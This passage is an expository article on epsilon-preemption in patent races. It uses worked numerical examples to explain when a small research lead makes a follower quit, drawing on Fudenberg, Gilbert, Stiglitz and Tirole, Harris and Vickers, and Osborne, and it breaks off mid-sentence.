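# Epsilon-preemption: when a small lead makes the follower quit a research race

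## What a patent race is and what a small lead is said to do

Epsilon-preemption is a result in the economics of patent races. Under certain conditions, an arbitrarily small lead makes the rival drop out at once, and the leader then carries on as if it were alone. Mathematicians use "epsilon" for an arbitrarily small quantity, and to preempt a rival is to keep it out by moving first. Economists derived the result in the early 1980s, while debating whether competition to invent stays vigorous until someone succeeds or gives way early to monopoly. People now ask whether it applies to AI developers because they too spend very large sums on research where coming first may be worth far more than coming second. If AI systems do more and more of the research that improves AI, a lead of a few months might widen on its own, and it matters whether the developers behind would then give up or race harder.

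### One prize, two firms

In a patent race, several firms do costly research towards the same invention, and the first to make it gets the patent. The losers get little or nothing, and they can't recover the money they spent on research (economists call such money "sunk"). At any moment, though, a firm can compare its progress with its rivals' and decide whether to keep paying for research or stop.

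Two drug companies are looking for the same compound. The patent is worth $100 million, and research costs each company $2 million a month. Nobody knows when the discovery will come, but a company that has worked longer is more likely to make it this month. A company's *experience* is its accumulated research, measured here in months worked. Its *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time of making the discovery, given that it has not yet made it. Suppose the hazard rate grows with the 3.5th power of experience, scaled so that a company working alone needs 35 months on average. The hazard rate is then about 0.2% a month after one year of work, 2.3% after two years and 5% after thirty months. A month of research pays for itself only when the hazard rate times the prize exceeds the monthly cost, so the rate must be above 2%. Reaching that rate takes about 23 months, and the money spent before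 then is an investment in experience.

A company alone in this race expects to spend $70 million on a $100 million patent, a profit of $30 million ignoring interest. If two companies start together and both go on until one succeeds, the discovery comes after 30 months on average, and each spends about $60 million for an even chance at the patent. That chance is worth $50 million, so each expects to lose about $10 million. When one firm racing alone expects a profit but two that both race to the end expect losses, the race has *room for only one*, and economists call it a natural monopoly.

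The expected loss from staying in the race disappears after a few months because money already spent no longer counts in the decision to continue. Five months in, each company has spent $10 million that it can't recover. It faces about 25 more months, or $50 million, for the same even chance as before, so continuing now breaks even, and a little later it is profitable. If both companies get through the opening months, neither has any reason to leave. A company that is going to quit should therefore quit early, and each would much prefer that the other did.

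If one company starts a month before its rival, it is the *leader*, the firm with more experience, and the rival is the *follower*. The leader's hazard rate is slightly higher at every date, so if both race to the end, the leader wins about 53 times in 100 and the follower 47. The expected profits, counted from the day the follower starts, are roughly as follows.

| Who stays in the race | Leader | Follower |
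|---|---|---|
| Both, to the end | −$6 million | −$12 million |
| Only the leader | $32 million | 0 |
| Only the follower | 0 | $30 million |

The one-month lead changes little. Neither company wants to run the whole race against the other, and the follower would make nearly as good a monopolist as the leader.

### Empty threats

Suppose the follower announces that it will stay in no matter what. If the leader believes this, it expects to lose $6 million by staying and nothing by leaving, so it leaves, and the follower collects its $30 million. These two plans form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither company could gain by changing its plan while the other kept to its own.

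The follower's threat to stay in the race is empty, as a two-move version of the race shows. The leader decides whether to stay or quit for good, and the follower sees that decision before making the same choice. If the leader stays, the follower would lose $12 million by staying and nothing by quitting, so it quits. A leader that works this out beforehand stays in and earns $32 million. Reasoning from the last decision back to the first is called *backward induction*. A set of strategies in which every threat would be in the player's interest to carry out if the moment came is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, an idea due to the game theorist Reinhard Selten.

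*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), which named epsilon-preemption, allows only equilibria of this kind. It points out that without the restriction, preemption is so easy that followers can preempt leaders, as the follower tried to do with its announcement.

The outcome of the two-move game depends on the order of moves, not on the month's head start, so the game does not show that a lead wins races. If the follower first commits itself to staying and the leader chooses last, the leader compares a loss of $6 million with zero and quits. In a real race neither firm moves last, since both decide repeatedly. A theory of small leads therefore has to explain why the follower's threat is always the one that fails.

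### Models in which nobody can be ahead

Vickers's Oxford thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), starts from a footrace in which running hurts, and running faster hurts more. A runner who begins some way behind may decide that effort is futile and not try, and then the leader need not run particularly fast either. Vickers calls this a conjecture, and the best-known models of research competition at the time gave no way to check it.

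In Loury's 1979 model, each firm pays a lump sum at the outset, which fixes its hazard rate for the rest of the contest. Lee and Wilde (1980) replaced the lump sum with a running cost that each firm pays until one succeeds. Reinganum's *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (1982), which builds on a 1981 paper, looks much more like a race because it lets firms vary their effort over time and in response to one another's accumulated knowledge.

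All of these models, though, rest on the exponential distribution. A firm that researches at a constant rate *x* has made the discovery by time *t* with probability 1 − e^(−xt). If a firm has built up *u* units of knowledge without success, the chance that *z* further units will also fail is e^(−(u+z)) divided by e^(−u), which is e^(−z) and doesn't depend on *u*. At equal effort, a company with five years of unsuccessful research therefore has the same chance of making the discovery this month as one that started today. Economists call such models memoryless.

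A formula from Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, makes it easy to see what is missing. He writes a firm's hazard rate as

h = λu + γz^ψ

where *u* now stands for current effort and *z* for accumulated knowledge. The numbers λ and γ say how much each contributes, and ψ says how steeply the value of knowledge rises. Memoryless models are the case γ = 0, in which old work counts for nothing. The drug companies above are at the other extreme, with λ = 0 and ψ = 3.5: only experience counts, and today's spending matters because it adds to experience. Fudenberg and his co-authors make the same choice in the model that yields their main result.

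With γ at zero, no firm can be meaningfully ahead. In Reinganum's model, firms can react to each other's knowledge, but in equilibrium their effort depends only on the date. Vickers showed that even this dependence arose because Reinganum discounted costs but not the prize and gave the contest a fixed final date. When he discounted both and moved the final date further and further into the future, effort became constant and matched the special case of Lee and Wilde's simpler model with the same cost function. Effort is constant because, if nobody has succeeded by next week, the firms will then face the same contest they face today.

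The memoryless assumption also removes the pressure to quit. In Lee and Wilde's model a firm with hazard rate *x* expects a profit of

(xV − c) / (r + X) − f

where *V* is the prize, *c* the running cost, *r* the interest rate, *X* the sum of all the firms' hazard rates and *f* a fee for entering. The rival's effort appears only in the denominator. It shortens the contest and so shrinks a firm's gain, but it cannot turn a running gain into a running loss. Only the entry fee can make the whole venture a mistake, and a firm that has paid the fee cannot recover it by leaving. So firms that enter compete until someone makes the discovery. Vickers remarks that these are not, properly speaking, models of races, because in a race past effort matters. He does not mean it as a severe criticism, since their inventors had built them for other purposes.

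### Models in which any advantage is decisive

A second group of economists left out chance. In the deterministic models of Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) and of Gilbert and Newbery (1982), research spending fixes the date of invention, so the race becomes an auction won by the firm that is prepared to spend the most.

In Dasgupta and Stiglitz's model, every firm loses its bid, the amount it spends, whether or not it wins. Vickers explains that if all the firms choose at once, no set of definite bids is stable. A firm with a losing bid would rather have bid nothing, two tied firms would each rather bid slightly more, and a firm whose rivals bid nothing wants the smallest positive bid, which does not exist. Dasgupta and Stiglitz avoid this problem by letting one active firm commit first. That firm spends the full value of the patent, and the others stay out.

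Gilbert and Newbery studied an established monopolist and an outsider competing for a patent that would let the outsider into the market. Suppose the monopoly is worth $100 million, and two firms sharing the market would earn $40 million each. The outsider will then pay up to $40 million for the patent. The monopolist would lose $60 million if the outsider entered, so it will pay up to $60 million, and it wins with a bid of $40 million. The monopolist wins however small the gap between the two limits. If the firms would earn $49 million each by sharing the market, the monopolist would pay up to $51 million and the outsider up to $49 million, and the monopolist would still get the patent.

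Other economists soon challenged this argument. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that it assumes nobody can sell a patent afterwards. In her reply, *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum questioned the assumption that invention is certain. In Vickers's account of her argument, uncertainty may even reverse the result, because the monopolist already earns profits from the market and the outsider does not. Gilbert and Newbery answered that the difference came from the order of moves, not the uncertainty.

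Vickers points out a more basic limitation of these models for studying small leads. Each firm makes a single bid, so nobody falls behind, catches up or reacts to anything during the race. The decisive advantage is being keener to win or moving first, rather than having done more of the work. Fudenberg and colleagues nonetheless treat both papers as forerunners of their own, and the papers are similar in that the favoured firm can outdo anything its rival might sensibly try, so the rival does not try.

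### The claim of 1983

By then, theorists had models of patent races in which firms competed to the very end and models in which they did not compete at all. Richard Gilbert and Joseph Stiglitz had helped develop the second kind. In their 1983 paper with Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, they named the no-competition outcome "ε-preemption", described both outcomes as extreme cases, and looked for cases in between.

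They claim that a head start of any size makes the follower quit, provided the leader can be sure of remaining the favourite until the race ends. In the drug example, even a 47% chance of winning does not keep the follower in the race. To stay in, a follower needs some chance of becoming the favourite itself by passing the leader in accumulated progress, which they call *leapfrogging*. Making the discovery first by luck, while still behind, does not count as leapfrogging. This also answers the puzzle that the two-move game left open. If the follower can never pass, the leader is always the first to reach the point where staying is profitable even against a rival that stays, and both firms can see this from the start.

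Later writers have tended to remember the 1983 paper for a narrower result. Doraszelski, for example, groups it with models of multistage races with certain progress, where the slightest advantage of one firm drives the other out, and adds that random progress weakens this conclusion. That description fits one of the paper's three examples, a race of fixed length in which firms see each other's work after a delay, as the delay approaches zero. But the main proof uses an example with random discovery and no stages. The remaining example, which has stages that end at random, shows how a follower can find it worthwhile to compete.

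It therefore pays to keep apart four conditions that summaries of the result tend to run together:

- Progress is certain, so that a given amount of research always brings a firm the same distance closer to the discovery. The main proof of 1983 does without this.
- Progress is visible. Each firm sees what its rival has done with no *information lag*, the delay that would let a follower gain ground before the leader could respond.
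- Overtaking is impossible, as long as the leader keeps working.
- There is room for only one. If both firms could expect a profit from racing to the end, the follower would simply stay, however far behind it was.

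## Why the follower quits when progress is certain and visible

The argument is easiest to check in a race where progress is certain and visible. Harris and Vickers (1985) solved such a race in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* to find out whether the follower would quit, and exactly how far behind he had to be before he did. They and Fudenberg and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions. According to Vickers, he and Harris finished a first version in February 1983 and learned of the other group's work only that summer, when Richard Gilbert sent them copies.

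Two firms start at known distances from a finishing line, and the first to reach it wins a prize that can't be divided. They take turns choosing how much to spend. A firm can't recover what it spends, and it moves forward by an amount that depends only on that spending. Its rival sees the move before making its own, so each firm always knows exactly where the other stands. Vickers notes that if the firms moved simultaneously, the model would have no equilibrium unless they randomized. An earlier version gave each firm a fixed number of turns, but too much then depended on who went first, so in the published version the firms' choices determine how long the race lasts.

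Harris and Vickers found that the loser never spends anything, and that the winner often behaves exactly as it would if it were the only firm in the race. If the rival's presence does change the winner's behaviour, it does so only in the first stage. Which firm wins depends on how much each firm values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future, how efficiently it turns money into progress and how far it starts from the finish.

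Their proof covers any distances and a wide range of costs. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, works through a much smaller race in which one can check every position by hand. Vijay Krishna suggested this simplification to him.

### A race in single and double steps

Two firms, A and B, take turns. On each turn a firm can stay put at no cost, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4. The prize is worth between 6 and 7 to each firm, and the exact figure makes no difference. The loser gets nothing. If one firm stays put and the other then does the same, the race ends and neither gets the prize.

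Taking two steps in one turn costs a firm 4, but spreading them over two turns costs 2. A firm with no rival would therefore always take one step per turn, and it would start only if the finish were six or fewer steps away, because seven steps cost more than the prize is worth.

The pair (4, 3) denotes the race in which A has four steps to go and B has three. We can solve it by backward induction, starting with the shortest race.

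At (1, 1), suppose that A has the turn. It takes its last step and wins. If it waited, B would win instead.

At (2, 1), with A to move, a single step would leave A one step from the finish, and B would then win. A double step costs 4 and wins a prize worth at least 6, so A takes it. A also takes a double step at (2, 2), because B would answer a single step with a double step and win. At (1, 2), A takes the one step it needs. So when both firms are within two steps of the finish, the firm whose turn it is finishes immediately.

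The first lopsided position is (2, 3), where A is two steps from the finish and B is three. If B has the turn, it can move one or two steps, but A can then finish on its next turn. Anything B spends is wasted, so it stays put. A knows this and has no need to hurry, so it takes its two steps one at a time, for a total cost of 2. The same reasoning holds whichever firm moves first and however much farther back B is.

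That result helps solve the next group of positions. At (3, 3), with A to move, a single step brings A to (2, 3), a position it is already known to win. A finishes in three single steps at a total cost of 3. At (4, 4), A must take a double step to (2, 4) and then two single steps. If it began with a single step, B would take a double step from four to two and could then finish one step at a time. A's total cost is 6, which leaves a profit of less than 1. A also wins from (4, 3) if it moves first, again by taking a double step to get within two steps of the finish before B does. So when both firms are three or four steps away, the firm that moves first wins.

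A rival five or more steps from the finish can't interfere with a firm that is three or four steps from it. From (4, 5), the most B can do is take a double step to (4, 3), but A would then take a double step to (2, 3) and win. So B doesn't move, and A advances one step at a time.

At five and six steps from the end, the size of the prize starts to limit how a firm can move. A firm six steps out could take a double step to four, but that and the four single steps after it would cost 8, more than the prize, so it can afford to win only by single steps. At (5, 6), B therefore has no useful move. If B takes one step to five, A steps to four on its turn and its lead is safe. A wins whichever firm moves first. At (5, 5) and (6, 6), the firm with the first turn takes one step and the other gives up.

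The winner from each starting position is as follows.

| | A has 1 to go | A has 2 | A has 3 | A has 4 | A has 5 | A has 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B has 1 to go** | first mover | first mover | B | B | B | B |
| **B has 2** | first mover | first mover | B | B | B | B |
| **B has 3** | A | A | first mover | first mover | B | B |
| **B has 4** | A | A | first mover | first mover | B | B |
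| **B has 5** | A | A | A | A | first mover | B |
| **B has 6** | A | A | A | A | A | first mover |

In every cell, only one firm ever moves, and this would be true even if the prize were worth a thousand. In the drug race, by contrast, a valuable enough patent would have kept the follower in. When progress is certain, a beaten firm knows it has no chance of winning, so spending money on research isn't worthwhile however large the prize.

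### How small a lead is enough

In this table, a firm with a two-step lead always wins. A firm with a one-step lead wins whoever moves first at two steps against three, four against five, and five against six. At one against two and three against four, the firm that moves first wins, even if it is behind. So on this coarse grid the smallest possible lead does not always make the rival quit, and the result falls a little short of epsilon-preemption.

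The follower quits because of limits on how far a firm can afford to move in one turn. Harris and Vickers calculate a series of critical distances from the finish for each firm, ignoring its rival. The first is the greatest distance from which the firm could finish in a single turn without losing money, which is two steps in Osborne's race. The second is the greatest distance from which it could reach the first in a single turn and still not lose money overall, which is four steps. The next two are five and six steps. These distances divide the track into bands of one to two steps, three to four, five, and six. If the firms are in different bands, the one in the nearer band wins. If they are in the same band, the firm whose turn it is wins by moving at once into a band where its rival can't follow.

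In Vickers's terms, a firm in the nearer band is in its safety zone, and two firms in the same band are in a trigger zone. Whether a tiny lead decides the race depends on the size of the trigger zones, which depends on how long each turn lasts. If the firms can respond to each other every week instead of every year, neither can get far before the other reacts. Vickers showed that the trigger zones shrink as turns become shorter, and in the limit they collapse into a line separating the positions where A has the race to itself from those where B does. For two identical firms, the line runs through the positions where they are level.

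This is epsilon-preemption, in which any lead puts the leader on its own side of the line and the follower spends nothing. It also removes the defect of the two-move game, where the order of moves decided everything, because moving first now matters only when the firms are tied.

The collapse depends on an assumption about the cost of speed. Vickers requires that the distance a firm could cover in one turn by spending the prize's full value must shrink to zero as turns get shorter. That holds if costs rise steeply with speed, as they usually do in research, where ten times the staff won't finish a project in a tenth of the time. If going twice as fast only cost twice as much per week, a firm could cover the whole distance in a single turn, however short. Whoever moved first would then win, regardless of who was ahead, as long as both firms could afford to cover their remaining distance.

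### The threat to speed up

In the race from (3, 3), A spends 3 and B spends nothing. A wins only because it could take a double step, though it never takes one. Someone watching might wrongly conclude that B had never been a serious competitor.

Suppose B refuses to give up. A takes its first step, to (2, 3), and B responds with a step to (2, 2). A's plan now calls for a double step. A finishes at a total cost of 5 and still makes a profit, while B has lost 1. B can work this out in advance, so the threat of the double step is enough to deter it, and A can continue at the pace it would have chosen with no rival.

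Osborne shows that the threat is still credible from (4, 4), even though carrying it out would leave A with a loss. A opens with a double step to (2, 4), which costs 4. Suppose that B, instead of giving up, also takes a double step, to (2, 2). To win, A must then take another double step, which brings its spending to 8 for a prize worth less than 7. If A stops instead, it loses the 4 it has already spent. If it takes a single step, B wins with a double step and A loses 5. If it takes the double step, it loses only between 1 and 2, because it can't recover the first 4 and spending another 4 wins a prize worth more than 6.

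So A would carry out the threat, even though it would then regret entering the race. B would have wasted 4, and together they would have spent 12 on a prize worth less than 7. Sunk costs make the leader's threat credible, just as they kept both drug companies in the race after the opening months. If the leader could recover its first 4 by quitting, it would do better to do so, and B would know that.

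A wins the race from (4, 4), but B's presence lowers A's profit even though B never moves or spends anything. Alone, A would take four single steps and earn a profit between 2 and 3. With B level, A has to rush its first turn, which cuts its profit to below 1, and then it returns to single steps. This pattern is behind Harris and Vickers's finding that competition affects only the first stage, but it is uncommon. When A moves first, a player hurries in only four of the 36 positions in the table: (2, 1), (2, 2), (4, 3) and (4, 4).

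All of this assumes that B reasons backwards correctly and cares only about its own profit, and people don't always do either. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Backward induction predicts that the proposer will offer next to nothing and the other will accept. Osborne describes the first experiment, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran with 42 economics students in Cologne in the late 1970s. The proposers asked for 65% of the money on average, and over two sessions the responders turned down almost 20% of the offers. One explanation he gives is that people are used to dealing with each other repeatedly, which makes a reputation for refusing bad offers worth having. Firms that expect to meet in later races have the same reason to stay in a losing one, but the step race leaves this out because it happens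 only once.

### A leader that runs short of money

A threat to spend works only if the firm has the money. Osborne illustrates this with a variation on the race from (3, 3) in which A still moves first but its debt may never exceed 3, while B has no debt limit.

The limit of 3 is exactly what A would have spent without it, but it prevents A from ever taking a double step, which changes the induction from the bottom up.

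At (2, 2) with A to move, A would double and win if there were no limit. With the limit, A can only take a single step or wait. If it takes a single step, B doubles and wins. If it waits, B takes a single step to (2, 1), and A loses because it still can't double. B therefore wins from (2, 2) even though A has the turn. B also wins from (2, 3) when B has the turn, because a single step takes it to (2, 2) with A to move.

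The race starts at (3, 3) with A to move. If A takes a step, the position becomes (2, 3) with B to move, and A loses from there, as shown above. If A stays put, B steps to (3, 2) and A can never catch up. So A spends nothing and loses a race that it would have won at a cost of exactly 3, while B finishes in three single steps.

A needed to be able to spend 5. With a limit of 4, it would still have lost. If it opened with a single step, a double step would then bring its debt to 5, and if it opened with a double step, it would use up all 4 and have nothing left for the last step. With a limit of 5, A wins again and spends only 3, because the money it could still spend helps keep the follower out. Osborne concludes that a debt limit can change the outcome even when it is higher than anything the firm would actually have spent.

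The limit hurts A only because B doesn't share it. If neither firm could owe more than 3, neither could double, so both would have to advance one step at a time, and A would win because it moves first.

### A follower that wants the prize more

So far both firms have valued the prize equally. In that case, a race that starts at (4, 3), with A one step behind, goes to whoever moves first. But if the prize is worth between 6 and 7 to A and only between 3 and 4 to B, A wins this race no matter who moves first.

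B would never pay 4 for a double step, since the prize is worth less than that to it, so it can only take single steps. Suppose B moves first and takes a single step to (4, 2). A takes a double step to (2, 2). B moves to (2, 1), and A takes another double step and wins. The two double steps would cost A more than the prize is worth, as in the race from (4, 4), but at each turn A would do better to go on than to stop. B foresees this and stays put. A then takes four single steps and makes a profit of at least 2, even though it started behind.

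A smaller difference in keenness has a smaller effect. In an exercise by Osborne, the prize is worth between 4 and 5 to B, so a double step is now worthwhile for B, but only if it finishes the race. Working back through the positions shows that A wins from (4, 4) whoever moves first. From (5, 4), where A is a step behind, A wins only if it moves first. That is still an improvement for A, because against an equally keen rival it would lose from (5, 4) whoever moved first.

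The bands make these results easy to read off. For each kind of firm, the distances from the finish fall into bands as follows.

| Firm | First band | Second band | Third band | Fourth band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize worth 6 to 7 | 1–2 steps | 3–4 | 5 | 6 |
| Prize worth 4 to 5 | 1–2 steps | 3 | 4 | none |
| Prize worth 3 to 4 | 1 step | 2 | 3 | none |
| Prize worth 6 to 7, debt limit of 3 | 1 step | 2 | 3 | none |

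At (4, 3), the keen firm is in its second band and its half-hearted rival is in its third, so the keen firm wins. The last two rows are identical, so a firm that badly wants the prize but can't borrow more than 3 has no better threats than a firm that hardly wants the prize.

Patience and efficiency also affect the race by moving the boundaries between the bands. A more patient firm loses less of the prize's value to waiting, so it will race from further away. A firm that gets more progress for its money can cover more ground in a turn. Vickers works out an example with very short turns and two firms that have the same technology, in which speed rises less than in proportion to spending. If speed rises with the square root of spending and the firms are equally patient, a firm that values the prize four times as highly as its rival can start up to twice as far from the finish and still race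 unopposed.

Any lead in distance is decisive between identical firms, but a small lead may not matter if the firms differ in skill, patience or how much they want to win. The firm that is behind may then be the one that can relax. Forecasting that the follower will quit therefore requires estimating what each firm would pay to win, as well as knowing who is ahead.

In Vickers's main illustration, all these advantages belong to the same firm. The patent is worth more to an established company because it already has a sales network, which a newcomer would have to build before selling the new product. The established company probably also has more research experience, which puts it closer to the finish, and it may be able to borrow on better terms. In a companion paper, *Patent Races and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1985), he and Harris assumed that the established firm cares only about stopping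 the newcomer. They found that it could do so even if it was further from the finish, was worse at research and had less at stake, because a firm that only wants to block its rival doesn't have to finish the race.

### What the firms have to know about each other

Both firms in these races know all the relevant facts: the distances, the costs, the value of the prize to each firm and how much money each has. Under the debt limit, B moves against A because it knows that A can't afford a double step. If B believed that A had plenty of money, it would expect the double step and stay out, and A would win even though it couldn't carry out the threat.

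Osborne suggests, but does not prove, that this kind of uncertainty might bring both firms into the race. A firm that doesn't know its rival's costs may think it has a fair chance of being the stronger one. It then has a reason to compete until it learns otherwise from the rival's behaviour, and both firms spend money in the meantime. Vickers considered a race in which one firm doesn't know how much the other values the prize, and judged it too hard to analyse with the game theory of 1985. He pointed out that even a much simpler bargaining game has many equilibria once the players are unsure about each other.

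Vickers also considered firms that know the gap between them but not how far away the finish is, which may be closer to real research. He showed that an equilibrium exists under certain conditions, but could not show what the firms do in it. Harris and Vickers (1987) later made progress itself uncertain in *Racing with Uncertainty*. They found that the leader then makes more effort than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap between them closes.

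## Why a small lead can decide a race even when discovery is random

In the step race, the follower quits because it can't win. In real research a follower usually could win, because nobody knows how far away the discovery is and a less experienced laboratory sometimes makes it first. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that a small lead can still make the follower quit, even when staying in the race would give it almost as good a chance of winning as the leader.

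### Two firms that can only stay or quit

In the main proof, two firms compete for a patent worth V, and research costs each of them c a year. The race has no stages and no finishing line. At any time, a firm can either keep working or quit for good. It can't speed up by paying more or save money by slowing down. Its experience is therefore the time it has spent on research, and its hazard rate h rises with experience. The firms are identical except that the leader starts earlier, and each always knows how long the other has been working.

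Because the pace is fixed, a late starter can't catch up with a crash programme, so the leader's hazard rate stays higher for as long as the leader keeps working. The ban on re-entering the race matters less, since a firm that took a break would only fall further behind. Fudenberg and colleagues impose it to rule out "supergame" phenomena, meaning arrangements that players can sustain by rewarding and punishing each other in a game with no last date. They don't need the ban in a race with separate periods and a fixed last date.

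In a short time dt, a firm pays c·dt and has a chance h·dt of winning V. On average it gains (hV − c)dt, provided that neither firm has already made the discovery. Adding up these gains gives the firm's expected profit:

Π = ∫ e^(−rt) S(t) [h(t)V − c] dt

The integral runs from the date the firm enters, r is the interest rate, and S(t) is the chance that the race is still going at date t. S(t) equals e raised to minus the integral of the two firms' combined hazard rate from the start of the race to t.

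A rival affects a firm's profit only through S(t). hV − c is negative while a firm has little experience and turns positive later. A rival makes the race less likely to last until then, so the firm still bears most of its early losses but has a smaller chance of the later gains that would offset them. A project that would be profitable for a firm on its own can therefore lose money when a second firm joins. This can't happen in the memoryless models once a firm has paid to enter, because hV − c never changes sign in those models.

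In a simple example without discounting, the patent is worth 100 and research costs 10 a year. A firm has no chance of making the discovery in its first six years, and after that its hazard rate is 0.5 a year. It spends 60 before it has any chance of success, then gains 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 a year on average until the race ends. A firm on its own would need two more years on average, so it expects to make 80 − 60 = 20. If two firms start together and neither quits, their combined hazard rate after six years is 1 a year, so the race lasts only one more year on average and each firm expects to lose 60 − 40 = 20.

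Proposition 1 of the 1983 paper has three conditions:

- A firm racing alone expects a profit.
- Two firms that both race until the discovery expect losses, so there is room for only one.
- The leader enters before the follower, by however little.

Fudenberg and colleagues show that under these conditions the race has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the leader does research until it makes the discovery and the follower drops out at once.

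### The point of no return

The example meets the first two conditions. To meet the third, give the leader a head start of one month.

If neither firm ever quit, the leader would reach six years of experience a month before the follower. During that month only the leader could make the discovery, and it would do so about 4% of the time. If it didn't, the two firms would then be equally likely to make the discovery first, so the leader would win 52% of races and the follower 48%.

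The remaining cost, however, falls as the race goes on. When the leader has about 1.84 years of experience, the race will last another 5.2 years on average and cost each firm 52. The leader's 52% chance of winning 100 is also worth 52, so it breaks even by staying, even if the follower never leaves. A day later it expects a profit from staying, so it has passed its point of no return and nothing the follower does can make it quit.

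At this date the follower has 1.75 years of experience, less than the roughly 2.16 it needs to reach its own point of no return. Continuing would cost the same 52 for a chance worth 48. Since the leader is certain to stay, the follower expects to lose 4 by continuing, so it quits.

Both firms can work this out on the first day. The leader knows that the follower will be gone within two years. The follower can't hurt it before then, because neither firm can make the discovery in its first six years. The leader can therefore expect the same profit of 20 as if it were alone, so it never has a reason to leave. The follower knows this too. It would spend about 17.5 and then have to give up, so it doesn't start.

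The general case needs a longer argument because the follower might make the discovery during the early years, and each firm might stay in for a while in the hope that the other will leave. Fudenberg and colleagues first show that a firm facing a rival that is sure to stay gains nothing by racing for a while and then quitting. A firm would only want to quit while hV − c is negative. Since the hazard rate rises with experience, hV − c must also have been negative at every earlier date, so the firm would only have lost money by racing.

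Suppose the leader in the example might quit at some point, and that the last date at which it might do so is when it has 18 months of experience. After that date the leader is certain to stay, so the follower, with 17 months of experience, must either leave immediately or race to the end. It would lose about 7 on average by racing to the end, so it leaves. But then the leader would do better not to quit just before 18 months are up, because by waiting a moment longer it would have the race to itself, which is worth 35. This contradicts the assumption that the leader might quit at 18 months.

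The same contradiction arises at every other date. If the follower had enough experience to want to stay, the leader, which has more, would have even more reason to stay and would not have been about to quit. So the leader never quits, and the follower, which can't outlast it, never does any research.

The follower can't make the leader quit in the same way. It would have to stay in the race until it was certain not to drop out, but by then the leader would already be certain to stay too.

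Fudenberg and colleagues show this on a graph with the leader's experience on the horizontal axis and the follower's on the vertical axis. Because the firms are identical, their break-even curves are mirror images across the diagonal. While both firms work, each gains a year of experience per year, so the race moves along a 45-degree line. The head start puts that line on the leader's side of the diagonal, where it meets the leader's break-even curve first.

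A shorter head start moves the line closer to the diagonal, but the line still meets the curves in the same order. In the example, the follower reaches its point of no return about five months after the leader if the lead is one month, and about five days after if the lead is one day. Either gap is enough to decide the race. If the firms start at the same moment, both break even at two years, and the argument no longer determines which of them will leave. A leader with a nine-month head start is already at its point of no return on the day the follower would begin.

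Fudenberg and colleagues assume in their proof that the hazard rate rises continuously with experience, whereas in this example it jumps from zero to 0.5 and stays there. They say that they could drop the continuity assumption, but that the proof would be more complicated. The argument still works here because the leader's hazard rate is never below the follower's and is above it for one month.

### Why a 48% chance doesn't keep the follower in

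A follower that raced to the end would win almost half the time, always by making a lucky discovery while still a month behind.

The follower's calculation already includes the chance of such luck, which is why staying is worth 48 to it and not zero. But 48 is less than the remaining cost. Overtaking the leader in experience while the race was still going would help in a different way, because the follower would then reach the point of no return first and the leader would have to quit.

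A follower with no hope of becoming the favourite may still compete if quitting would save it little money, so Fudenberg and colleagues' conclusion that it must have some such hope is too strong on its own. Suppose that two firms work in secret and find out about each other only when the leader has three years of experience and the follower has two years and eleven months. From then on, the leader expects to make 12 by racing to the end and the follower expects to make 8, so neither quits, although the follower will be behind until the race is over. The 1983 proof allows for this, since in its equilibrium strategies a follower quits only if its experience is below a critical level. An arbitrarily small lead decides the race only if the firms can see it early, while most of the money is still unspent.

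The proof also requires the firms to be equally efficient. If research cost the follower 9 a year instead of 10, the follower would reach its point of no return with about 1.63 years of experience, when the leader had 1.71. The leader, which needs 1.84 years to reach its own, would then face a rival that was certain to stay, and by the same backward induction it would quit at the start. The follower would win without having to catch up in experience. In this example, a cost saving of about 8% is enough to cancel a one-month lead.

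Fudenberg and colleagues add that firms that differ in efficiency probably also don't know each other's costs. They suggest that both firms may then compete for a while until the less efficient or less motivated one drops out. This could happen without any leapfrogging.

### No cheap way to stay in

The 1983 paper lets firms choose only between working at full pace and quitting. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, objected that this severely restricted firms' ability to vary their effort and made the paper unsuitable for studying how effort changes as a race unfolds.

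The restriction rules out cutting the budget and waiting, which many real followers can do. In Doraszelski's model, a firm chooses its effort u and pays u^η/η, where η is greater than 1. As effort falls towards zero, so does the cost, but the firm's accumulated knowledge still gives it some chance of making the discovery. A firm can therefore stay in the race at almost no cost and never expect a loss from doing so, so the second condition of Proposition 1 fails however far behind the follower is.

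Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin (2002), in *Optimal Rules for Patent Races*, point out that Doraszelski's model has no epsilon-preemption, and take this as evidence that the nature of a race depends heavily on how economists model its dynamics. The cost of staying in the race is a large part of the difference. A follower is in the position that Fudenberg and colleagues describe if it must run an expensive laboratory to keep any chance of winning, but not if it can keep a few researchers on the problem and build on what it already knows.

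Fudenberg and colleagues thought that their result did not depend on the fixed pace, because their race with delayed observation also approaches epsilon-preemption, even though firms in it can choose between two speeds. But the slower speed still has a definite cost, and a firm can't go any slower without stopping.

### When both firms can make a profit

So far, the prize has been too small for both firms to expect a profit if they both stay in the race. If the patent is worth 200 instead of 100, the follower stays in. The next table shows expected profits for various prizes, measured from when each firm starts. The last two columns assume that the leader has a one-month head start and that neither firm quits.

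| Value of the patent | One firm alone | Each of two firms that start together | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | −10 | −35 | −34 | −36 |
| 100 | 20 | −20 | −18 | −22 |
| 142 | 62 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 200 | 120 | 30 | 34 | 26 |

If the prize is 70, neither firm enters, and if it is 100, only the leader races. If it is 200, both firms expect a profit from racing to the end, so each stays in whatever the other does. The leader can't drive the follower out by threatening to stay, because the follower's expected profit of 26 already assumes that the leader stays. The follower therefore keeps racing even though the leader is certain to remain the favourite throughout.

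The row for 142 is an in-between case. Two firms that started together could both make a small profit, but a follower that started a month late would lose about 1, so it would quit. If it were only a week behind, it would stay. A lead can therefore drive out the follower even when two firms starting together could both profit, but this is not epsilon-preemption because the lead must exceed a certain size.

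In the example, there is room for only one when the patent is worth between 80 and 140. More generally, if a firm must work for T years before it has any chance, and its hazard rate is h from then on, the condition is

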